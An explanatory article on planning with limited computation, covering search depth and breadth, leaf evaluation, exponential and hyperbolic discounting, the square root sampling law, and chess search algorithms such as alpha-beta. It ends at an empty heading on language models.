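# Planning with limited computation: search depth, breadth, accuracy and time preference

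## What a planner with a fixed budget must choose, and what time preference is

Planning with limited computation is the problem of deciding what to do when working out every consequence of every option would take too long. A chess player with ten minutes on the clock faces this problem, and so does a family choosing a holiday. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have written about it since the 1950s, each group mostly in its own vocabulary. One main question is how an agent should divide a fixed amount of computation between looking further ahead, considering more options and judging each option more accurately. An agent that runs out of computation also tends to neglect later consequences, and the other main question is whether that neglect is a preference for the near future or only looks like one.

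### The tree and the budget

A decision tree shows what an agent could do. The root is the present situation, and each branch is an option that leads to a new situation with its own options. The number of options at each step is the branching factor. *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning* (Moreno-Bote and Mastrogiuseppe, 2021) uses the example of a holiday, where the traveller picks a country, then a city in that country, then a restaurant in that city. With a branching factor of b, there are b^k situations k steps ahead. If the traveller has ten options at each step, there are 1,000 possible holidays after three choices and a million after six.

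An agent searches the tree by following branches forward, assigning a value to the situations where it stops, and working backwards, assuming that it would take the best option at each situation. Depth is how many steps ahead the agent looks. Breadth is how many options it considers at each step, which can be far fewer than the tree contains. If the search stops before the tree ends, the agent needs a leaf evaluation, an estimate of the value of everything that comes later. A chess player who looks four moves ahead and then counts the pieces is using a crude leaf evaluation. Accuracy is how close the estimate is to the true value. The budget is the fixed amount of computation the agent may use before it acts.

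Suppose the budget is 1,000,000 evaluations, all spent at the end points of the search, and every situation offers 10 options. A full search reaches 6 steps, because 10^6 is 1,000,000. An agent that considers only 3 options per step reaches 12 steps, since 3^12 is 531,441 and a thirteenth step would need about 1.6 million evaluations. If single evaluations are unreliable, the agent may prefer to keep all 10 options and average 10 samples per end point. The budget then covers 100,000 end points, so the search reaches 5 steps. In general, the depth d is the largest whole number for which b^d × n stays within the budget, where b is now the breadth and n is the number of samples per end point.

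| Options considered per step | Samples per end point | Depth reached | Evaluations used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 6 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 1 | 12 | 531,441 |
| 2 | 1 | 19 | 524,288 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 590,490 |

Each extra step of depth multiplies the computation needed. Ten times the budget lets the full search look one step further and the three-option search two. Accuracy seems easier to improve. Giving up one step in the ten-option tree frees enough computation to average ten samples, which cuts the typical error by a factor of about 3.2 if their errors are independent. Narrowing the search adds by far the most depth, but the planner then keeps the best sequence only if the right option is on the shortlist at every step. An agent that picked its 3 options at random would keep the best 12-step sequence about once in 1.9 million tries. If the right option made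 the shortlist 95 per cent of the time at each step, the agent would keep the sequence 54 per cent of the time.

The exact figures depend on what counts against the budget. Moreno-Bote and Mastrogiuseppe count every situation the agent samples, including those along the way, so a full six-step search of the ten-option tree takes 1,111,110 samples and slightly exceeds the budget. The useful search depth also varies from problem to problem. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, define an "effective planning window", the smallest number of steps W that a planner must look ahead for its choices to be optimal. For a task of T steps with A actions at each, they show that some learning algorithm needs at most T²A^W samples. A long task can therefore take little computation to plan if its window is short.

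### Why standard decision theory leaves the matter out

These trade-offs don't arise in standard decision theory. An agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility, and the theory assumes that the agent has already drawn every logical conclusion from what it knows, an assumption philosophers call logical omniscience. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the classic illustration of the problem in 1967. To comply with the theory, someone who must bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. A sensible person would give each of the ten digits a probability of one tenth, but the theory rules this out because the digit follows from things the person already knows. The philosopher Ian Hacking replied that the problem is entirely general, since it concerns all logical consequence. Savage suspected that a theory accounting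 for the effort of thinking would run into paradox, but he could not prove it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry.

Chess has the same structure as the bet on π. The rules determine whether each position is won, drawn or lost, so a logically omniscient player who knows the rules does not need to search.

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon proposed starting with the computing powers that organisms actually have. Two years later he called this approach bounded rationality. He treated a limit on computation as a constraint like an animal's top running speed, which restricts what the animal can do even though the limit is internal. His model separates the options that exist from the smaller set that the agent "considers". It also allows very coarse values. A man selling his house may count any price above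 $15,000 as satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory. If offers come one at a time, he can accept the first satisfactory one without ranking all the offers he might have had.

Simon's chess example shows how much such shortcuts can reduce search. The player looks for clearly won positions, picks a move that might lead to one, and then checks the opponent's replies. Simon estimated that sixteen moves, eight a side, allow about 10^24 legal lines of play, or roughly 32 options a move. With his procedure he had to examine fewer than 100 lines, equivalent to about 1.3 options a move. The estimate is rough and rests on two middle-game positions that he tried out himself. Simon noted that the saving depends on enough of the won positions being recognisable as won. The procedure reduces search by relying on the player's judgement of where a line ends up.

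### Discounting and the effective horizon

A shallow search loses more when the agent cares more about what lies beyond it. Researchers usually express this concern for later rewards with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. A reward t steps away then has a weight of γ^t. This is exponential discounting, which economists took from an article Paul Samuelson published in 1937. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, quote Samuelson calling it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave this way. Economists more often state a discount rate ρ, with γ = 1/(1+ρ), so a factor of 0.9 corresponds to a rate of about 11 per cent a step and a factor of 0.99 to about 1 per cent.

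Hyperbolic discounting instead gives the reward a weight of 1/(1+kt), where k is a positive number that sets how steeply the weight falls. The weight falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

| Delay in steps | Exponential, γ = 0.9 | Exponential, γ = 0.99 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.37 | 0.09 |

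Under hyperbolic discounting, a preference between two rewards can reverse as they get closer, while under exponential discounting it cannot. Many people would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.2 a day makes the same choices. She values $110 tomorrow at $91.67, so she takes the $100 now. From a month away, she values the $110 at $15.28 and the $100 at $14.29, so she prefers the larger sum. An exponential discounter prefers the $110 if 1.1γ is greater than 1, however far off the pair is. Callender (2022), in *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?*, traces the authority of the exponential form to a 1955 proof by the economist Robert Strotz that, among discount functions that depend only on the delay from the present, only the exponential guarantees that a person who keeps reconsidering a plan will keep confirming it.

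People's stated choices mostly fit the hyperbola better. In a 1981 study by the economist Richard Thaler, the median respondent wanted $20 in a month, $50 in a year or $100 in ten years instead of $15 now. Those answers imply yearly discount rates that fall from 345 to 120 to 19 per cent. But Frederick and colleagues report that the decline in rates across studies disappears once they exclude studies with horizons of a year or less. They also describe an experiment by Daniel Read, who asked people about a 24-month wait and about the three 8-month waits that make it up. The discount rate was about the same for each of the shorter waits, and together they produced more discounting than the single long one. This suggests that discounting depends on how finely the experimenter divides the interval, which no discount function would predict.

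An exponential discounter has an effective horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps, which is 10 steps for a factor of 0.9 and 100 for a factor of 0.99. The number comes from adding up the weights: 1 + γ + γ² and so on for ever equals 1/(1−γ), so at 0.9 the whole infinite future weighs as much as ten steps at full value. Programs that plan by tree search usually turn a discount factor into a search depth by this same formula, according to Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. It is a measure of scale and should not be mistaken for a wall, since more than a third of the total weight lies beyond it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) has a stricter definition, the number of steps that holds all but a chosen share of the weight. If that share is 1 per cent, the horizon is 44 steps at 0.9 and 459 at 0.99. (Laidlaw and his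 co-authors use "effective horizon" for something else again, a number of look-ahead steps that describes how hard a problem is.)

A full search with a million evaluations and ten options per step covers six steps. If rewards can arrive at every step, those six steps carry 47 per cent of the total weight for an agent with a discount factor of 0.9, but only 6 per cent for one with a factor of 0.99. The leaf evaluation has to estimate the rewards from all later steps.

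### Pure time preference and what resembles it

A discount factor specifies how much weight a later reward gets, but not the reason for that weight. Frederick and colleagues therefore distinguish time discounting, which covers any reason for caring less about a later consequence, from time preference, which is the preference for having a given amount of utility sooner. Pure time preference in this sense means caring less about an outcome only because it comes later, rather than because of risk, growth or ignorance. It also excludes cases where a date matters for some other reason, as in Strotz's example of champagne that is worth much less to him the day after his birthday. Whether pure time preference is rational is a separate question, and philosophers have generally judged it more harshly than economists have.

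Of the other reasons to favour earlier rewards, risk is the most easily confused with time preference. The Scottish economist John Rae observed in 1834 that sailors and soldiers are spendthrifts, and that the same people live frugally once they move somewhere healthy. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) gives the example of a robot that may break down at any step with probability 1−γ. Maximising its expected total reward without discounting is equivalent to discounting by γ, so a robot with a 10 per cent chance of failure per step should plan as if its discount factor were 0.9. This is as-if discounting, behaviour that looks like discounting but comes from something other than time preference.

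Risk can produce the hyperbolic curve too. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) presents a result that Peter Sozou published in 1998. If an agent does not know the rate at which a fatal danger strikes (the hazard), and its beliefs about that rate follow an exponential distribution with mean k, then its expected chance of surviving to time t is 1/(1+kt). The longer the agent survives, the lower the hazard it should expect. If it starts out expecting a hazard of 0.1 per step and is still alive ten steps later, it should have lowered its estimate to 0.05. So we can't tell from the shape of a discount curve alone whether someone is impatient or merely unsure of surviving to collect the reward.

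Another reason to prefer money sooner is that someone who expects to be richer later will get less out of an extra dollar then. If the value of consumption to her rises with its logarithm, and she expects to consume twice as much in ten years, a dollar in ten years is worth half a dollar today even though she weighs both dates equally. In 1930 the American economist Irving Fisher showed that measuring the trade-off at the point where consumption is the same in both periods removes this effect and leaves pure time preference. Even someone with no impatience also has reason to prefer early money because she can invest it and earn a return.

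Of the explanations for time preference, poor foresight most resembles limited computation. Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk argued in 1889 that people form an incomplete picture of their future wants, either because they lack the power to imagine them or because they will not make the effort. Arthur Pigou wrote in 1920 that "our telescopic faculty is defective". Both were explaining time preference, but they described an error in estimating future pleasures, and a person can underestimate a pleasure while caring about it as much as any other. A search that stops early makes a similar error. An agent that looks six steps ahead in the ten-option tree and values everything beyond at zero will ignore a large reward at the seventh step, just as if it did not care about that step. With ten times the budget, it would find the reward and pursue it, whereas an agent that did not care about the seventh step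 would still ignore it. Writers disagree on whether the six-step cut-off still counts as a form of discounting.

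## How many options to examine, and how accurately

A planner with a fixed budget must choose between examining more options and examining each one more accurately, even when the decision has only one step. A shopkeeper choosing a supplier, for example, could order one trial item from each of twenty firms or ten items from each of two. This trade-off is known in the literature as the breadth–depth dilemma, where "depth" means the number of samples per option, not the number of steps ahead.

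### Committing every sample in advance

Moreno-Bote, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues (2020), in *Heuristics and optimal solutions to the breadth–depth dilemma*, model an agent choosing among many options. The agent knows how success rates are distributed across options, but not the rate of any particular one. It has C samples, each of which reveals one success or failure for one option, and it must assign them all before seeing any results. It then chooses the option with the highest estimated success rate.

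In the simplest case, every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n successes in L samples, the best estimate of an option's rate is (n+1)/(L+2). A single sample gives an estimate of 2/3 if it succeeds and 1/3 if it fails.

Suppose the agent has four samples and can only choose an option that it has sampled. If it samples four options once each, at least one succeeds with probability 15/16, and the agent chooses an option with an expected success rate of 2/3. If all four fail, the expected rate is 1/3. The average is 0.646. If it samples two options twice each, the better record is two successes with probability 5/9, one with probability 1/3 and none with probability 1/9. The expected success rates are then 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which average 0.611 when weighted by these probabilities. So sampling four options once each is better than sampling two options twice each.

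For M options with L samples each, the expected success rate of the chosen option is

1 − [1^M + 2^M + … + (L+1)^M] / [(L+1)^M × (L+2)].

With 100 samples, the formula favours a very different split.

| Options sampled | Samples per option | Expected success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.750 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.853 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.869 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.817 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.663 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.500 |

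An agent that samples a hundred options once each will see about fifty succeed. It can't tell these apart, so it has to pick one at random, and their average success rate is 2/3. Four options were enough to reach 0.646, so the other ninety-six add only 0.021. Ten options are much less likely than a hundred to include an outstanding one, but the best of ten still has an average success rate of 10/11, or 0.909, and sampling each option ten times is enough to achieve most of that.

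The same reasoning shows how the best split changes with the budget C. On average, the best of M options has a success rate 1/(M+1) below perfect, however well the agent knows them. When many options have succeeded on all L of their samples, the agent can expect a success rate of at most (L+1)/(L+2), which is 1/(L+2) below perfect. Since M × L equals C, reducing one shortfall increases the other, and the best compromise is for both M and L to grow with the square root of C. Moreno-Bote and colleagues call this the square root sampling law. An agent with a hundred times the budget should examine only about ten times as many options. An agent with 100 samples should ignore 90 of the 100 options it could have tried.

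The law does not hold for small budgets. With up to five samples, the best even split is one sample per option, while with six it is three options sampled twice. The switch comes at about three samples in a "rich" environment, where most options are good, and at about ten in a "poor" one, where good options are rare and the agent has to examine more options to find one. The best number of options drops abruptly at the switch, but the two splits have similar payoffs there. With six samples, three options sampled twice yield 0.667 and six sampled once yield 0.661.

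Uneven splits can do slightly better. With four samples, giving two to one option and one each to two others yields an expected reward of 0.653, because the extra sample helps to break ties between options with the same record. One rule is to give each examined option one sample for budgets up to seven, and to examine roughly √C options for larger budgets. When all success rates are equally likely, this rule loses at most about 5 per cent of the best possible reward. In a poor environment the loss approaches 10 per cent at budgets of around ten samples. For budgets above 100, the difference is negligible.

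### Why the answer can be five

The samples in this model come in whole units, so an agent with four samples can examine at most four options. *Optimal Allocation of Finite Sampling Capacity in Accumulator Models* (Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote, 2022) instead lets the agent divide a fixed amount of time as finely as it likes, though it must still decide the whole allocation in advance. While the agent attends to an option, it accumulates noisy evidence about that option's value, and the noise averages out more the longer it attends. The agent's capacity is the variance of values across options, multiplied by the total time and divided by the variance of the noise. At a capacity of 1, an agent that spent all its time on one option would still misjudge that option's value by about as much as options typically differ from one another.

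When capacity is far below 1, the agent does best to divide its time equally among five options. This holds for any distribution of values with finite variance. The agent's gain over choosing at random is proportional to E/√M, where M is the number of options examined and E is the average of the highest of M draws from a standard normal distribution. Examining more options raises E, but dividing the time among them multiplies the error of each estimate by √M. The ratio E/√M is largest when M is five.

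| Options examined | E | E/√M | Share of the best possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 77% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 94% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 99% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.52 | 100% |
| 6 | 1.27 | 0.52 | 99% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.49 | 94% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.42 | 80% |

The peak is very flat. An agent that examines three options or ten still gets 94 per cent of the available gain, so it has little reason to examine exactly five. Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote note that shoppers typically narrow their choice to between two and five options, and argue that such short lists may be a good use of limited resources rather than a sign that the mind can hold only a few things at once. The calculation is consistent with that explanation, but a small memory would produce short lists too. A better test would vary how much time people have and check whether the number of options they examine stays near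 five while time is short, then rises as they get more.

At high capacity, the best number of options to examine grows again, but how fast depends on the kind of evidence and the spread of values. When values are spread evenly between two limits, it grows roughly with the cube root of capacity. The best of M options falls short of the upper limit by about 1/M, while the error of an estimate shrinks with the square root of the time spent on it, and the two balance when M is proportional to the cube root of capacity. The first model gives a square root instead because success-or-failure samples are unusually informative about options that almost always succeed. When values follow a normal distribution, there is no upper limit, so a wider search can always turn up something much better, and the best number of options grows almost in proportion to capacity. In all the cases that Ramírez-Ruiz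 and Moreno-Bote tested, the time per option also grows with capacity.

The two models also differ on uneven splits of time. With continuous evidence, exact ties almost never occur, and dividing time equally is best. The support for equal division is mainly numerical. Searches started from random allocations kept ending at an equal one.

### How people divide their samples

In *Balance between breadth and depth in human many-alternative decisions*, Vidal, Soto-Faraco and Moreno-Bote (2022) turned the first model into a game about buying apricots. On each round, a player received some coins and a ring of unfamiliar suppliers. The player spent each coin on one apricot from any supplier they chose, and learned which apricots were good only after spending every coin. The player then bought 100 apricots from one of the sampled suppliers, aiming to collect as many good ones as possible over the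 whole game.

The study analysed data from 126 people recruited online, after excluding another 26, mostly for scores no better than chance or for repeatedly choosing the worst supplier they had sampled. Half played with 2 to 10 coins and ten suppliers, and the other half with 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 coins and 32 suppliers. On average, 25 per cent of a supplier's apricots were good in the poor environment, 50 per cent in the neutral one and 75 per cent in the rich one. Ninety participants played in one environment and 36 in all three.

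People with two or three coins sampled nearly as many suppliers as they had coins, but the ratio fell to around 0.4 suppliers per coin with the largest budgets. A power law described the pattern well, with the number of suppliers growing as the number of coins raised to a power close to 3/4. The theory predicts a sudden switch away from one coin per supplier, but people's behaviour changed gradually. Noise in their choices or averaging over people who switched at different points could have smoothed out the switch.

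An exponent of 3/4 need not contradict the square root law, whose exponent is 1/2, because the law describes large budgets and no one in the experiment had more than 32 coins. At 32 coins, an exponent of 0.7 gives about 11 suppliers, while the square root gives fewer than 6. At the smallest budgets tested, the best policy is to spend one coin per supplier, which corresponds to an exponent of 1 and raises the exponent of any single curve fitted to the whole range. Vidal and colleagues therefore fitted the same curve to the optimal numbers of suppliers.

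| Environment | Exponent of the best policy | Average exponent of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.877 | 0.795 |
| Neutral | 0.732 | 0.705 |
| Rich | 0.612 | 0.688 |

On this comparison, people came close to the best policy. They correctly sampled fewer suppliers when good ones were common, but they didn't adjust enough. They examined too few suppliers in the poor environment and too many in the rich one, and their exponents did not differ significantly between the neutral and rich environments. One plausible reason is that the ideal agent knows the exact distribution of success rates, whereas participants heard only that most suppliers had a low, average or high proportion of good apricots. In the poor and rich environments, their choices moved closer to the best policy in the second half of a block of rounds.

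Participants also tended to divide their coins equally among the suppliers they sampled, whereas the best plan often puts extra coins on a few suppliers to break ties. Even splits make the final comparison easier, since three good apricots out of four are better than two out of four. Vidal and colleagues found that on rounds where the best plan was not one coin per supplier, participants earned on average 3.5 per cent less than that plan would have. The loss was 8.7 per cent in the poor environment and about 2.5 per cent in the other two. These figures include every kind of mistake on those rounds, so they don't isolate the loss from splitting evenly. Poor final choices can explain little of the loss, because participants picked the best of the suppliers they had sampled about 96 per cent of the time.

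It is less clear how far the results extend beyond the game. Participants who had just played in a poor environment sampled more suppliers than was optimal in the next one, and those coming from a rich environment sampled fewer. This carry-over persisted into the second half of the block. In comments published with the study by Vidal and colleagues, reviewers asked whether such habits reflect how people gather information in general or only how they solved this task. They also objected that a power law summarises behaviour without explaining the thinking behind it. The fitted power law predicted people's choices better than the optimal policy did, but it has an exponent that can be adjusted to each person, which the optimal policy lacks.

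Outside the laboratory, people must also decide how much of their budget to spend on each decision. In *Fluctuations in Sequential Many-Alternative Decisions Reveal Strategies Beyond Immediate Reward Maximisation* (2025), Vidal, Damiani and colleagues gave 40 participants a stock of coins to spread over 10 or 20 purchases, with an average of two to four coins per purchase. When good suppliers are common, the best plan is to spend about the same on every purchase. When they are rare, a few coins are unlikely to find one, so it is better to concentrate coins on some purchases and leave others to chance. Participants varied their spending more than was optimal, often saving coins for later, though they lost little by doing so.

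### When results arrive one at a time

In both models and both experiments, the agent must allocate all its samples before seeing any results. This fits someone ordering trial goods or a funder choosing vaccine candidates to test, but someone thinking through a decision usually learns something from each thought before starting the next.

In the four-sample example, an agent that sees each result immediately can keep sampling an option while it succeeds, move to a new one as soon as it fails, and finally take the option with the highest estimate. This rule gives an average success rate of 0.676, the highest possible, compared with 0.653 for the best plan made in advance. With feedback, the agent doesn't need to decide beforehand how many options to sample. The number depends on the results, ranging from one if every sample succeeds to four if every sample fails.

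For larger budgets, Moreno-Bote and colleagues tested a limited form of feedback. Their agent samples in waves, and each wave goes to the options with the most successes so far. The best first wave is broad and later ones concentrate on the most promising options, so the agent examines more options than it would without feedback. It still ignores most of the available options when the budget is large. An agent that follows the square root law without feedback gets within 9 per cent of this agent's reward at every budget. However, the agent with feedback has to fix the size of each wave in advance, so the gap could be wider for an agent that can choose every sample based on earlier results.

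Moreno-Bote and colleagues suggest that chess players may follow the square root law. By one estimate, a player imagines about 100 moves before choosing. Under the law, these would be 10 candidate moves with about 10 continuations each, and players reportedly consider between 6 and 12 candidates. This is weak evidence, because the model assumes that all options look alike at the start, while a chess player can recognise some moves as bad without any search. An agent that can already tell good options from bad should examine fewer of them. A player also sees where one continuation leads before imagining the next. Moreno-Bote and Mastrogiuseppe expect such feedback to favour looking further ahead in a tree of several steps, as in chess, because the agent can abandon poor branches early.

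## Looking far ahead at few options, or a short way ahead at many

In a decision with several steps, a planner with limited computation can't look as far ahead if it examines more options at each step. Moreno-Bote and Mastrogiuseppe conclude that a planner should usually examine about two options per step and look as far ahead as its computation allows. Early chess programmers also preferred narrow search, but since the 1970s the stronger programs have come closer to examining every legal move. The two findings are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about what the planner knows where its search stops.

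### Two options per step

In Moreno-Bote and Mastrogiuseppe's model, every situation in an endless tree holds a good or a bad reward. A good reward is worth 1 and occurs with probability p, and a bad one is worth −p/(1−p), so the average reward is zero. Each sample reveals the reward in one situation. The agent chooses where to use all its samples before seeing any results, then takes the best path through the part of the tree it has sampled. Anything beyond that part is worth zero on average.

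Suppose p is one half, so that a bad reward is worth −1, and the agent has 12 samples. The model then gives these values:

| Options per step | Steps covered | Expected reward of the best path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | 2, plus three-quarters of the third | 1.92 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 1 | 1.00 |

An agent with one option per step learns a lot about one path but can't choose another. An agent that samples 12 first steps will almost certainly find a good one, but the reward for a single step can't exceed 1. Longer paths can yield more, and two options per step are enough to obtain much of that reward. A full search with two options per step is worth 0.5 for one step, 1.19 for two and 1.95 for three. A third option at every step would improve the choice, but with a large budget it would also make the search about 37 per cent shallower.

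When p is one half, two options are best at every budget, and one or three do much worse. Moreno-Bote and Mastrogiuseppe found the same optimum across most of the budgets and values of p they tried. They also let the agent thin out its samples over the last few steps, which extends the search slightly and raises the reward a little.

A deep, narrow search rarely finds a perfect path. Let P(d) be the chance that a tree of d steps contains a path with only good rewards. An option starts such a path if its own reward is good and an all-good path of d−1 steps follows it, which has probability p × P(d−1). The search fails only if all b options fail, so

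P(d) = 1 − [1 − p × P(d−1)]^b, with P(0) = 1.

With two options per step and p at one half, the chance that at least one path has only good steps is 0.75 for one step, 0.61 for two, 0.52 for three and 0.26 for ten, and it continues to fall towards zero. With three options it levels off at 0.76. In general, it levels off above zero only if b × p is greater than 1, meaning that each situation offers more than one good option on average. Missing a perfect path matters little to an agent that adds up its rewards, because a ten-step path with one bad reward is still worth 8 when p is one half. It would matter a great deal on a mountain route where one bad step ruins the whole plan, and two options per step would be too few there.

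The main exception to the two-option rule is a poor environment combined with a small budget. If p is 0.01 and the agent has six samples, trying six first steps is worth 0.049, while trying two options at each of two steps is worth 0.039. Moreno-Bote and Mastrogiuseppe call the advantage of breadth marginal. They also report that always using two options can lose up to about 40 per cent of the best possible reward, but that reward is very small in this case. Always using 20 options per step does far worse, losing around 40 per cent or more over large parts of the range.

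The case for sampling exactly two options per step also depends on a restriction in the model, though the case for depth does not. The agent must stay on branches it has sampled until they run out, even where all of them are bad and an unsampled branch would be worth zero on average. If it could switch to an unsampled branch at any point, then with 12 samples and p at one half, a single line of 12 steps would be worth 2.32, because the agent could follow it to its most profitable point and leave. Two options per step would be worth 2.00. In the poor environment, the broad plan and the two-option plan would each be worth 0.059.

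### Full-width search in chess

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) estimates that a typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, which makes about 10^120 lines of play in a 40-move game. A machine that checked one line every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. A chess program therefore has to stop searching early and estimate the value of the positions it has reached. Shannon's example evaluation counts a queen as 9 pawns, a rook as 5 and a bishop or knight as 3, with small corrections for weak pawns and the number of moves available. The program assumes that White will choose the moves that raise this value and Black the moves that lower it, and works backwards from the positions where it stopped to the present one.

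Shannon distinguished two kinds of chess program. Type A examines every legal move to a fixed depth. Chess Programming Wiki's *Type B Strategy* quotes his description of the selective Type B, which follows forceful lines as far as possible, evaluates only reasonably stable positions and skips pointless lines. Stability matters because counting pieces in the middle of an exchange can mislead. When queens are being exchanged, White may be a queen ahead until Black recaptures, and a search that stopped there would badly overrate White's position.

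Shannon expected type A programs to be slow and weak, but early results didn't show whether he was right. UC Irvine's course notes *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997) describe a type A program on the MANIAC-1 computer that looked four plies ahead in 12 minutes and beat weak players (a ply is one move by one side). A type B program on the faster IBM 704 looked equally far ahead in eight minutes and played like a passable amateur. The two are hard to compare because the type A program played a simplified game on a six-by-six board.

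A selective search may discard the best move before examining it. For example, a rule that picks out plausible moves may omit a quiet-looking move that sets up a decisive attack, and searching the remaining moves more deeply will not recover it. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, selective (type B) programs were more popular until the 1970s, when faster machines and better algorithms made full-width (type A) programs stronger. Most programs today are closer to type A but keep some selective features.

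The most important of those algorithms was alpha-beta pruning, which skips positions that can't affect the choice of move. A small example in Shannon's paper shows how it works, although he did not use the method himself. White has three moves, and Black has three replies to each. If Black replies as well as possible, White's moves lead to values of +1, −7 and −6. Suppose a program has found that the first move guarantees +1, and the first reply it examines to the second move leads to −7. It can drop the second move at once, because Black would never allow White more than −7 there. If the third move's strongest reply also comes first, the program evaluates five final positions instead of the nine in a full search, and still chooses the same move.

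The computation saved grows quickly with depth. With b moves per position and an even number of plies d, a full search evaluates b^d final positions, while alpha-beta evaluates 2 × b^(d/2) − 1 if it always examines the best move first. For 30 moves and four plies, that is 1,799 positions instead of 810,000. Since the number of positions falls to roughly its square root, the same amount of computation can search about twice as deep.

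An alpha-beta program saves no work if it examines the moves in the worst possible order, so programs use quick guesses to decide which moves to examine first. Selective programs use similar guesses to decide which moves to keep. A wrong guess can make a selective program discard the best move, whereas it only slows an alpha-beta program down.

Alpha-beta relies on two players having opposite aims. A family planning a holiday has no opponent who would steer it away from a good restaurant, so it can't rule out a city after finding one bad restaurant there. To rule out the city without checking the other restaurants, it needs other information about how good they could be.

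### What the planner knows where it stops

The leaf evaluation can supply that information, and its quality largely determines how deep a search needs to be. Shannon gives the extreme case of Nim, a game in which players remove matches from piles. If you write the size of each pile in binary and every column contains an even number of ones, the player to move is in a losing position. A player who knows this test has a perfect leaf evaluation and needs to look only one move ahead, but she must be ready to test every move because there may be only one winning move. At the other extreme, Moreno-Bote and Mastrogiuseppe's agent assigns a value of zero to everything beyond its last sample, so it can learn about later rewards only by searching further.

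Most planners are somewhere in between. Dearden and Boutilier (1994), in *Integrating Planning and Execution in Stochastic Domains*, note that a search to a fixed depth tends to favor immediate reward over long-term gain. They add a leaf evaluation to correct this, and show that a planner that knows the evaluation's maximum error can also examine fewer branches. If the evaluation is always within 1 of the true value, and one option is worth 7 while another is estimated at 4, the second is worth at most 5 and the planner can discard it without searching further. If the evaluation could be off by 4, the second option might be worth 8, so the planner would have to keep it. A more accurate leaf evaluation thus reduces both the depth and the breadth that a planner needs.

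### Two algorithms with guarantees

Chess has no chance events, but many planning problems do, and chance events make the tree much wider. A delivery robot choosing a route could end up in any of thousands of situations, each of which would need its own branch in a full tree. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) avoids building the full tree by using a simulator that returns a random next situation for any option. The algorithm simulates each of the k options m times, then repeats this from every resulting situation down to a depth of H. It then works backwards, averaging over the m outcomes of each option and taking the option with the highest average.

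The amount of computation is proportional to (k × m)^H and doesn't depend on the number of situations, which can even be infinite. The planner needs only the average value of the possible outcomes, which it can estimate even if the sampled tree misses nearly all of them. Kearns and colleagues prove that the resulting choices come within any chosen margin of the best possible expected reward.

This guarantee requires an extreme amount of computation. With two options, rewards of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a permitted error of 1 out of a possible total of 10, the formulas in the proof give 79 steps and about 55 billion samples per option, or roughly 10^872 simulations. These numbers are sufficient for every possible problem, and a practical program would use much smaller ones and give up the guarantee. But Kearns and colleagues also show that computation exponential in the horizon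 is unavoidable without further assumptions. Their algorithm isn't evidence for searching few options either, because it samples among chance outcomes but still tries every option at every step.

Sparse sampling also spreads its effort evenly, whatever rewards it finds. Optimistic planning, an algorithm by the computer scientists Jean-François Hren and Rémi Munos, uses each result to choose where to search next. In a problem without chance, where every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the agent discounts by γ per step, all rewards after the first d steps of a branch can add at most γ^d/(1−γ). Adding this amount to the discounted rewards already found gives the most that the branch could be worth. The algorithm always extends the branch with the highest total.

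When the algorithm picks a branch of d steps to extend, that branch's ceiling is at least as high as the best possible total, so the rewards already found on it add up to within γ^d/(1−γ) of that total. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the rewards on a chosen branch of 44 steps are within 0.1 of the best total, where totals can range up to 10.

How quickly the search gets that deep depends on the rewards. If one of two options always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, the algorithm goes straight down the good branch and picks a 44-step branch after 44 extensions. If every reward is 0, no branch looks better than another of the same length, so the algorithm has to search level by level and needs about 18 trillion extensions to reach the same depth.

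Moreno-Bote and Mastrogiuseppe leave open whether feedback during the search favours depth or breadth. They first expect it to favour depth, but later in the same paper they expect it to favour somewhat more breadth. Optimistic planning helps with this question because it can produce either result. It searches deeply when branches differ clearly early on, and stays broad when they are similar.

A planner can also learn in advance where alternatives matter. In *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space*, Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write rules for particular types of planning puzzle. Most of the rules must work however the planner applies them, so they need no search. A few mark points where the planner must try several candidates and go back if one fails. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, pushing the wrong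 box can leave it permanently stuck, so the choice of box is one such point. If a plan contains five of these choices with three candidates each, the planner tries at most 243 combinations, however long the plan is.

With these rules, the planner solved 1,709 of 1,890 test puzzles, most of them within a second. None of the three planners it was compared with solved as many. Those times exclude the time spent learning the rules for each type of puzzle. Still, the result shows that a narrow search can be reliable if the planner can identify which steps have only one option worth trying.

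### Many attempts or longer ones in language models

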